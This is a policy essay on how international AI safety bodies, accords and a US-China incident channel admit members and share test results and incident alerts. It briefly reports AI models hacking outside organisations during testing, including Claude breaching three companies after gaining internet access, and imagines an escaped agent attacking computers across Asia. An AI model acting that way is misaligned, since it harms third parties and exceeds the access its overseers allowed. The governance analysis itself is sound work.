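The Alliance is meant to be open, but it vets applicants. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, runs the process, and Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were waiting. He said the Alliance might not want some companies and organisations, but did not say what would disqualify them. A queue that long suggests that applicants are really checked, though it could just reflect a shortage of staff. The Linux Foundation does not sell a frontier model, which gives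 this arrangement an advantage over a club whose members may judge their own rivals.

Many more companies signed the open letter that led to the Alliance than joined the Alliance itself. The letter asked the White House to support open-source AI, and BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that more than 200 companies signed it, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. OpenAI and Google did not join the Alliance.

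Wide admission has affected what the Alliance can usefully share. A tool that detects intruders is more useful when more people use it, and a leak does little damage. Leaking a collection of working jailbreaks would do more damage, and a leak becomes more likely as membership grows. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with six members and 63% with a hundred. The Forum is small enough to share such material among its members, but the Alliance would need to restrict it to a smaller trusted group.

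Commercial rivalry may also limit what members share. Weatherford acknowledged that companies would ask whether sharing was good for their business, and pointed to the large number of participants as a sign of the Alliance's standing. Many companies are interested, but a company can join just to be seen and contribute nothing. Weatherford also said that Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the debate about regulating AI, so the Alliance has a political purpose as well as a technical one.

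Open membership does not prevent a group of companies from controlling a standard. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used safety code. The association that wrote the code let almost anyone join and vote, so the steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to attend its annual meeting, and plastic pipe lost by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court later held that competition law applied to what the makers had done. If the Alliance ever votes on standards, it will need a limit on votes per company or a rule that balances different interests.

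Microsoft belongs to both the Forum and the Alliance, so they have at least one link. But if Microsoft learned through the Forum of a threat to Hugging Face, it might not be free to pass on the details, because the Forum's agreement protects confidential material. A standing permission to send short warnings to a likely victim would solve this.

### Six signatures at the White House

The accord of 29 September had no admission process. President Trump hosted a large group of technology executives and signed it with six of them. The six were Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to the Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Nadella, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended without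 signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore leaves out two members of the Forum, Amazon and Microsoft, but includes xAI and Nvidia.

The one-page text asks each company to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to discuss industry standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties.

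aicentral, a newsletter critical of the large labs, argues that every signatory already did all this, and that the accord asks for less than some of them had publicly demanded that month. The guest list may help explain why. Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports. Huang had opposed the government-backed regulator. An accord built mainly on each company's internal controls was one that both could sign alongside Amodei, who wanted much more. The White House may have preferred a weak text anyway, so the membership is not a complete explanation. But a group of six can clearly produce something thin if its members disagree about the basic purpose.

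On 3 December, officials met the accord's signatories and announced dates for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

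The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The Standards Authority is supposed to certify auditors, but its founders hope to launch it only around the turn of the year, so the companies will probably have to choose their auditors before it has certified any.

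## Should China be inside, and what happens while it is not?

In November 2023, China and all ten of the Network's future members signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI, at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain. Six months later, China took no part in the leaders' session that produced the Seoul Statement, and it has never been a member of the Network. Neither China nor the members have published an application or a refusal, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members kept China out or China never asked to join.

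China has since set up its own safety association, led the founding of a world organisation for AI, and agreed with the United States to exchange alerts about AI incidents.

### An association that does not test

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began work in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in talks abroad. It is a coalition of existing institutions, so the government did not have to pick one of them. In mid-2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

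Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Singer and colleagues find its claim to government support credible but its exact relationship with the government unclear. Before admitting it, the Network's members would want to know whether it could promise that Chinese officials will keep a test log confidential or that a Chinese developer will lend a model, and it may be unable to promise either.

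China has testers outside CnAISDA. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published tests of Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk, including hacking and deception. CnAISDA could speak for China in the Network while the laboratory tested the models. This would not be very unusual, since France joined before it had an institute.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

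The Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn as a body that could set rules for AI (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, China's foreign minister counted 38 founders, none of them from the G7 or the European Union.

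Its admission rule is much simpler than anything the Network has published. Under the agreement, as Сытник summarises it in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, any state can join, each member has one vote in the council, and the organisation deals only with civilian AI. A state can also be an observer, as Bangladesh did. The headquarters will be in Shanghai. The organisation can accept voluntary donations from states, companies and individuals with the council's approval, but the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of gifts. China could therefore pay for most of the work while having only one vote.

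The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting. Two thirds of the members must attend, so a council of 38 needs at least 26, and if all 26 vote, 18 can carry a decision. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two members could then hold a valid meeting, and he warns that a single vote in favour could be enough, though only if the other member abstained, because one vote out of two is less than two thirds.

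China was the first country to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026)). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as both the date of the Russian government's decree and the date the agreement takes effect, so it has probably confused the two. With two known acceptances, the agreement is one short of the number required. The founders have nonetheless held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes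 WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

WAICO does not yet rival the Network in testing. RCC, a regional communications body to which six of the signatories belong, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. It mentions neither joint tests nor incident reports. The agreement creates no permanent panel of independent experts, and most members have limited technical capabilities, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes. WAICO is more likely to gain influence through standards. If 38 countries adopt the same rules for buying AI systems, developers will have a commercial reason to follow them.

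Governments can belong to both Waico and the Network, at least for now. RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists Kenya among the first 29 signatories, and Kenya is also a member of the Network. Singapore was considering an invitation. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

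American officials seem less relaxed about double membership. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Сытник reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in Pax Silica. It is only a draft, and nobody has proposed applying it to the Network. If it were applied there, Kenya would have to choose between WAICO and the Network, and the Network could lose its only African member.

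### What the Network misses without China

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and estimated that the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

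Suppose testers find in September that a new closed model can plan and carry out an attack on a hospital network. The company can add safeguards, watch for misuse and close accounts. If Raschka's gap applies to this skill, by December anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability, and no company will be able to cut off the people using it. For hacking, the British institute's comparison suggests a gap of four to seven months. With either gap, a network that tests only its members' models will find the danger first but won't test the models likely to spread it most widely.

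After the September summit, Donald Trump described a much larger American lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He may have been thinking of chips, or of unreleased models, which Raschka's comparison leaves out. The gap between public models matters more for an arrangement concerned with what criminals can get hold of.

Testers can download Chinese open-weight models without permission, and British testers have done so. The Network can therefore test most of these models after release without making China a member, which weakens this case for admitting it.

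Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so testing before release is more valuable for these models than for closed ones, and it requires the developer's cooperation. Outsiders also cannot download a closed Chinese model or see the logs of an accident in a Chinese data centre. The case for admitting China therefore rests mainly on early access to models and incident reports, and China would have to offer at least one of them for its membership to add much.

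Chinese officials may also have something to learn. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of them, "they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. This is an American official's account of his counterparts' thinking, so it deserves some caution. If he is right, showing Beijing what its companies' models can do might affect what those companies release next.

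### What the members could lose

If China were a member, the others would worry that its government might itself use the logs of successful simulated attacks, however securely it stored them. China would worry that American agencies might do the same with its results.

In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A joint test would produce far fewer answers than a company needs to train a model. Distillation is therefore a fairly weak reason to withhold ordinary test results, and a weaker reason for secrecy than the attack instructions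 in a log.

China would also probably not report its own incidents candidly. It was a full member of the World Health Organization, with a duty to report outbreaks, when Covid-19 appeared. In January 2020 a Shanghai laboratory published the virus's genome before the authorities had released one, and officials closed the laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Membership did not make the government candid, but excluding China would hardly have produced earlier warnings. Other governments hide things too. The US National Security Agency kept a serious flaw in Windows secret for years, and hackers used it in worldwide attacks after it leaked in 2017.

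The biggest drawback of admitting China might be how existing members react. The United States says it takes part in the Network partly to counter authoritarian influence, and in September it asked its own companies to keep new models even from Britain for a time. It would very likely share less if a Chinese official were present. Trump said of AI cooperation with China, "I'm not looking to open it up." American institutes could stop contributing confidential work, or leave. Admitting China would make the Network more representative, but the Network could lose the cooperation of the government with the most influence over the leading closed models.

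These objections are strong when members share attack logs and unreleased models. They are much weaker for published guidance and tests of models that were already public, which are most of what the Network has produced so far.

### Four things rivals might share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines four risks of cooperating on safety research: joint work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help one rival catch up with another, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. The paper concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to work on together. The verdicts below are based on how the same four risks apply to the material that testing and reporting arrangements handle.

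The Network should share its test methods with Chinese testers, except for secret test questions and detailed advice on defeating safeguards. It already publishes its main guidance, so they can read it whether or not China is a member. Working with them would also show whether both sides get the same score when they follow the same instructions.

A trial would be cheap. Testers in London and Shanghai could download the same open-weight model, run the same harmless tasks and exchange their complete logs. If their scores differed, the testers could look for the cause, as the Network's members did with their agent tests. Each side could also repeat the other's work, so a fabricated result would be easy to catch. China has no record of joint testing with the Network, and the trial would give it one without exposing anyone's secrets.

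**Members should share short incident alerts widely, and the details after the problem is fixed.** An alert such as "an agent is breaking into hospital systems from these addresses" lets the recipient block the addresses and does little to advance anyone's AI. It also reveals that something has gone wrong, and a hostile recipient might look for other victims before they can react, but the attack will usually reveal that much anyway.

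The technical details are riskier to share because a 2021 Chinese rule requires a company to tell the industry ministry about a flaw in its own network products within two days of learning of it. Western security researchers fear that intelligence agencies then see the flaw before anyone has fixed it. It is unclear whether the rule covers weaknesses in AI models, but anyone sending such details would be wise to assume that it might.

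Computer-emergency teams already cooperate in this way. China's national team and American teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which does not require members to share everything they know.

Which test results members share should depend on the model and the danger. Anyone can reproduce an overall score for a downloadable model, so withholding it achieves little. Members can also share a closed model's score once its developer agrees. Even when the model is public, they should withhold the full log of a successful attack and anything that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because a person who could in principle rediscover a dangerous recipe may still lack the skill or patience to do it.

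If testers find that a Chinese open-weight model is dangerous, they have good reason to tell its developer and the Chinese government privately before publishing, because the developer can still change its next model.

**Members should develop verification tools with China.** These tools let one side check another's claims without seeing all its secrets. For example, a company could compute a "fingerprint" of its model, a short string of characters that changes if even one of the model's parameters does. An inspector could later compute the fingerprint of the model in use and confirm that it is the model the testers examined, without the company having to hand over a copy. But compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also changes the fingerprint, and the check doesn't cover the tools and safeguards around the model.

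Neither side will trust a verification tool that only the other has built, because it may suspect that the tool is used for spying or gives false readings. Rivals therefore have a reason to work on verification together before they trust each other. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of estimating the size of the blasts. Research on the tools doesn't commit anyone to admitting inspectors, which would be a much harder decision.

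China could take part in all the recommended work as an associate, the rank that Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed for it in 2024. It could also join individual projects without a rank.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far preferred to deal with each other directly. In Beijing in May 2026, their leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formally set one up. On 20 September Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026)). Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November.

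In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account so far. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released. He said the United States had begun a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

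The wording "its models" could leave a gap. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the developer may not know about the attack. It is unclear whether China would owe an alert, or whether the United States should send one because it found out first.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers,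 and China had objected.

| Part of the plan | What officials have said | Public sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Begun, according to Bessent on 10 November | Talks between senior officials and leaders; no published agenda |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | No named contacts, definition of an incident or known alert |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected | None |

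Trade talks between the same two governments have moved further than the AI channel. Their new Board of Trade first met on 13 November, by video, China's commerce ministry told reporters, and a group on agriculture was to follow (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government has given a date for the first use or test of the AI channel. They may be working on it privately, but so far they have agreed to the channel and not yet shown that it operates.

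Having a channel does not guarantee an answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The centres that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 to reduce nuclear risks have a better record, probably because they carry routine messages, such as notices of missile launches. Their staff know that the link works and what a normal message looks like. The United States and China could likewise send a test alert every month and report minor incidents, so that both sides are used to the channel before a real emergency.

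Another difficulty with the channel, according to The Straits Times, is the lack of private-sector involvement. Developers often learn of incidents first, so if American companies had no duty to tell Washington quickly, it could keep its promise to Beijing and still send its alerts late.

### What everyone else can learn

Other governments have little claim to information shared through a two-party channel. Suppose China warns the United States that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking computers across Asia. Intelligence services commonly forbid recipients from passing on information without the sender's permission. If the channel works the same way, American officials might need Beijing's permission to warn Singapore.

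The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance that either may forward a short alert to any country in danger. Both already have a similar duty under the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which requires a party to notify potentially affected countries of an accident, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

They could also publish the alert form, the definition of a serious incident and the yearly number of alerts. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the mechanism sets a precedent that other countries may follow, but they can follow it only if they know what it is. If the form were published, Canada and Japan could use the same categories, and nobody would have to translate between two systems in a later arrangement. The yearly count would show whether the channel was in use without revealing what had happened.

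In the meantime, the Network's members can ask the United States to share what it learns about testing practices from its talks with China. The US institute belongs to the Network and could brief the other members without including China. But the Treasury secretary publicly represents the United States in the talks, and nothing published shows what part the institute plays in them, so it may have little to pass on.

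### Companies and researchers without their government

Chinese companies have sometimes joined safety arrangements that their government has not. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, was one of the 16 companies that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on safety testing and openness about what their models can do. None of them has signed the Paris Call.

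Joining a body that exchanges confidential warnings would be harder. In January 2025, the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Published information is generally exempt, so an American company can discuss public test methods with Zhipu, but it would need legal advice before sending unpublished technical details. The list has disrupted incident reporting before. In 2019, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams suspended Huawei after the United States listed the company.

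Chinese law also makes it harder for Chinese developers to share safety information abroad. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that much of the internet relied on, and told the volunteers who maintain it. They repaired it, and defenders around the world benefited. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly informed the ministry. The 2021 rule also forbids giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese developer could therefore probably warn OpenAI about a flaw in an OpenAI product, but might break the law by sending the same details to every member of a developers' club.

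A Chinese company could follow common test methods, publish its results and send short warnings to the maker of a faulty product, but it could not credibly promise to keep a secret from its own government. If an arrangement admitted such a company, the members should share with it only what they would be willing to let Chinese officials read.

Researchers have more freedom because most of their work is already public. Yao and other Chinese scientists have met regularly with Western colleagues such as Yoshua Bengio in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several things that AI systems should never do, including copying themselves without human approval. Such meetings can settle technical questions before governments are ready to discuss them, and Yao can pass the results to Chinese officials through his role in CnAISDA. The scientists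 cannot commit a company to lend its model or a ministry to report an accident. But they could run the trial in London and Shanghai on a downloadable model, with harmless tasks, before either government decides on membership.

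## Does a small or a large membership do more?

Germany, India and China would each bring the Network more models, languages or incidents to examine. That would extend its reach, meaning the share of relevant models, developers and incidents it covers. But existing members might share less with a larger group, which would reduce the Network's depth, meaning how much members must disclose, test or change because they belong. Economists and political scientists have studied this trade-off since the 1960s, mostly in the context of swimming pools, trade and pollution. Their conclusions apply to AI testing only where their assumptions hold there too.

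### The cost of one more member

James Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share something like a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the bill for the others but makes the pool more crowded. The club reaches its best size when the saving from one more member just offsets the extra crowding. If a good never gets crowded, membership has no upper limit.

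For a club of AI testers, the main form of crowding is the risk of a leak. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of secret hacking tests costs €10 million a year and the members split the bill equally. Suppose also that every additional member adds €100,000 to the yearly loss that each of them should expect from leaks. With *N* members, each one then bears

€10,000,000 ÷ *N* + €100,000 × *N*

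The best size is ten members. If leaks did four times as much harm, it would be five. Every extra contributor helps with published test methods, because leaking them does no harm.

Buchanan assumes that the club can keep outsiders out, which is true of confidential results and unreleased models. His simplest case also treats members as interchangeable, but testing institutes contribute different things, such as Kenya's knowledge of mobile-payment fraud and Singapore's testing platform. He also leaves out harm to non-members, but an AI agent that a club fails to report can attack anyone.

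In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal conjecture that governments restrict membership of their agreements when members are strongly tempted to break the rules, and when nobody can tell what a candidate wants. A demanding entry test helps in the second case, because a government that doesn't intend to cooperate will rarely do what is needed to pass. They expect a wider membership when the main dispute is over who gains, since a larger group has more to trade.

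All three conditions exist in AI testing. Companies and governments are tempted to hide incidents, and outsiders find it hard to judge what China would do with a test log. Both facts favour a small group. But governments also disagree about who should bear the cost of slower releases and who should get the best models, and a bargain over those questions has to include many of them.

The argument for keeping out rule-breakers also assumes that exclusion protects the members, which is true of test results but not of incident alerts.

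### Keen members first

A group can also change its size over time. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that governments will cooperate more deeply if the most eager ones start alone and admit others later.

Imagine five governments that want members to disclose 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of their test results. If all five start together and decide by majority, they will settle on 50, the middle position. If the three keenest start alone, they will settle on 70. Once the other two join on those terms, three of the five members will want a lower figure, so a simple majority could cut it to 50. If a change needs four votes, the figure stays at 70. Starting small therefore leads to more disclosure only if the founders also make their rules hard to weaken.

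The reluctant governments need a reason to accept 70 per cent, such as access to something the founders can withhold. Older clubs with staged admission offered such a reason, because foreign regulators would accept a newcomer's chemical data. The Network publishes its guidance, so it has much less to offer.

Downs and his colleagues are right to expect newcomers to inherit existing rules, and a country that joined the Network tomorrow would find the guidance already written. Their assumption that the founders remain keen and have what the others need is weaker for AI. The United States helped to found the Network, then asked its companies to withhold models from British testers for a time. Several of the keenest governments have no frontier developer at home.

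In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan showed that the trade-off depends on every member accepting the same level of commitment. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant newcomer need not lower the others' commitments. In the example above, each of the five governments could disclose the share it prefers. The keenest would still disclose 90 per cent, and the least keen would add its 10 per cent.

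Much AI testing suits Gilligan's approach. In the joint tests across languages, some institutes ran models while others translated prompts or graded answers. Similarly, one member could promise access to its companies' models and another could promise people to grade answers.

Secrets are harder to keep in a larger group. If ten institutes hold the same attack log, its safety depends largely on the institute with the worst computer security, however careful the others are. Members also need a common definition of an incident to compare their reports. And if reporting duties differ too much, a developer may move its riskiest work to the country that requires the least reporting.

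### Making it expensive to stay outside

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus studied how to keep a large club together. Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to them. He modelled a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members, and calculated which of 15 world regions would choose to join.

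Without a tariff, the club collapsed. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. With a price of $100, even a 10 per cent tariff, the highest tested, was not enough to keep every region in. A club that asks more of its members therefore needs a larger penalty for staying outside.

Access to the best AI models could serve the same purpose as the tariff. In June 2026 Donald Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, and G7 leaders then discussed a scheme to restore access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* also reports Emmanuel Macron's warning that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could switch it off at any moment. If an exclusion lasts too long, outsiders may therefore learn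 to manage without the club. They could use Chinese open-weight models instead, which are a few months behind the best closed ones.

Nordhaus's climate club has two advantages that an AI club would lack. A small tariff costs the countries that impose it very little, whereas withholding an incident alert may let an attack spread back to the members. Governments can also estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, but they have no comparable way to count incidents that a company has kept quiet, so an AI club would struggle to punish cheating whatever penalty it chose.

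It is also unclear who would impose the penalty, since the United States has the most valuable access to withhold but is the government that the others most want to bring in.

### Five developers, three or five members

The figures in this example are invented. Five developers account for 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of all serious incidents. The first three form a club and trust one another enough to report 80 per cent of their incidents. Together they cause 75 per cent of the total, so the club captures

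0.80 × 75% = 60%

A club of all five covers every incident, so it does better only if its members report more than 60 per cent of them on average.

How the first three members react to the newcomers matters more than the average reporting rate. If the first three go on reporting 80 per cent of their incidents, the larger club captures more incidents even if the newcomers report almost nothing, so a newcomer's secrecy does harm only if it leads the others to report less. If the newcomers report 40 per cent of their own incidents, they add 10 points to the total. The first three can then drop from 80 to about 67 per cent before the larger club captures fewer incidents than the smaller one.

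Reports are also of little use to people who don't believe them. Suppose outsiders suspect that three friendly companies tell the public only what suits them, and so act on only half of their warnings. They might act on 80 per cent of the warnings from a club that included the companies' rivals, since a rival would be glad to expose a false report.

| Club | Incidents its members cause | Share they report | Incidents captured | Share outsiders act on | Incidents outsiders act on |
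|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 75% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| All five | 100% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 40% |

The larger club now does more for outsiders, although it captures fewer incidents. At these levels of belief, its members need to report only 37.5 per cent of their incidents to match the club of three.

Adding members does not always make outsiders more likely to believe the warnings. If the two newcomers have the same commercial interests as the founders, outsiders may still act on only half of the warnings, and the figure for the larger club in the table would fall to 25 per cent. An independent check on the first three members might increase belief more than two extra companies would. Outsiders' belief also matters less when the members are the likely victims, because they can examine the evidence themselves.

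Nobody knows what share of incidents each developer accounts for. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* adds that Anthropic's model Claude breached three companies after a configuration error gave it internet access. All three developers belong to the six-member Frontier Model Forum, so a small membership can cover a good deal. But these are only the incidents that companies chose to disclose or could not hide, and a developer missing from the list may have disclosed less.

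### Twenty-two signatures in New York

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The declaration lists 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

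The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

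Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the call provides for no inspectors, and as Hindustan Times (2026) notes, it is non-binding, creates no UN body and specifies no thresholds. Its most demanding request asks companies for mandatory testing, which only a government or regulator can impose.

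The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, points out that Japan and India were also missing. Half of the Network's ten members signed (Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore). The other half includes the United States, which has the leading closed models, and Britain, which has perhaps the most capable institute.

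A government that does not sign a declaration does not necessarily oppose it. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some governments would rather launch their own text than sign someone else's. France launched its own, the Paris Call, seven weeks later, and Britain was already planning one.

The signatories look like the keen founders that Downs and his colleagues recommend, and other leaders can still sign the text. But the signatories have not created any benefit that a reluctant government would lose by staying out. They could create one for companies by controlling access to their markets. The European Union can already restrict a model that breaks its rules. If Canada, Australia, Singapore and the other signatories also made independent testing a condition of sale, a developer that wanted to sell there would have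 to accept testing whether or not its home government had signed. This would give a fairly small group influence over companies outside it, though a developer could respond by releasing its best models elsewhere first.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks seeking a worldwide agreement wastes time. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that negotiations would take years while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking. He has a good point about speed, but his remedy depends even more heavily on two governments, one of which is reluctant to place new burdens on its AI companies. Kenya would also get no warning of a coming attack just because other countries enforced their own laws.

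Singapore's leaders gave two reasons for signing the call that are hard to act on together. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wanted to "bring more countries along", while his digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that practical work must back up cooperation. Singapore has done much of the practical work in the Network, with far fewer partners than the call has signatories.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested another way to widen participation when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. He would begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that seriously affect global security. Narrow agreements let rivals join without agreeing about everything else. But a government can support such a ban without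 letting anyone check its laboratories, so verification would be harder to agree on.

### From Miami to Manchester

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN on 22 September that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. The G20 brings together the world's largest economies, including the United States and China.

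Burnham has since called the intended result the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street lists its four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of criminals. Burnham has also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, and the institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027, so Britain has about a year to negotiate.

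The G20 would include the home governments of nearly all frontier developers. But it chooses members for their economic weight, so Singapore, which helped lead all three of the Network's joint exercises, has no seat. Kenya takes part only through the African Union.

The G20 has already shown that its members can agree on a non-binding AI text. A few weeks before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, they unanimously endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American text that calls for rules specific to each sector and urges governments to avoid creating new AI regulators. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that China and Russia backed the principles and that the leaders were due to adopt them formally in December.

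The Carolina Principles have about as wide a membership as an agreement between major powers can have, and they ask governments to do less. Germany, Canada and Australia belong to the G20 and also signed the September call, which proposes a new international institution. A government can formally support both, since the Principles discourage new regulators and the call only asks states to explore an international body. But Burnham will find it harder to persuade a group that has just endorsed light regulation to accept testing and reporting duties.

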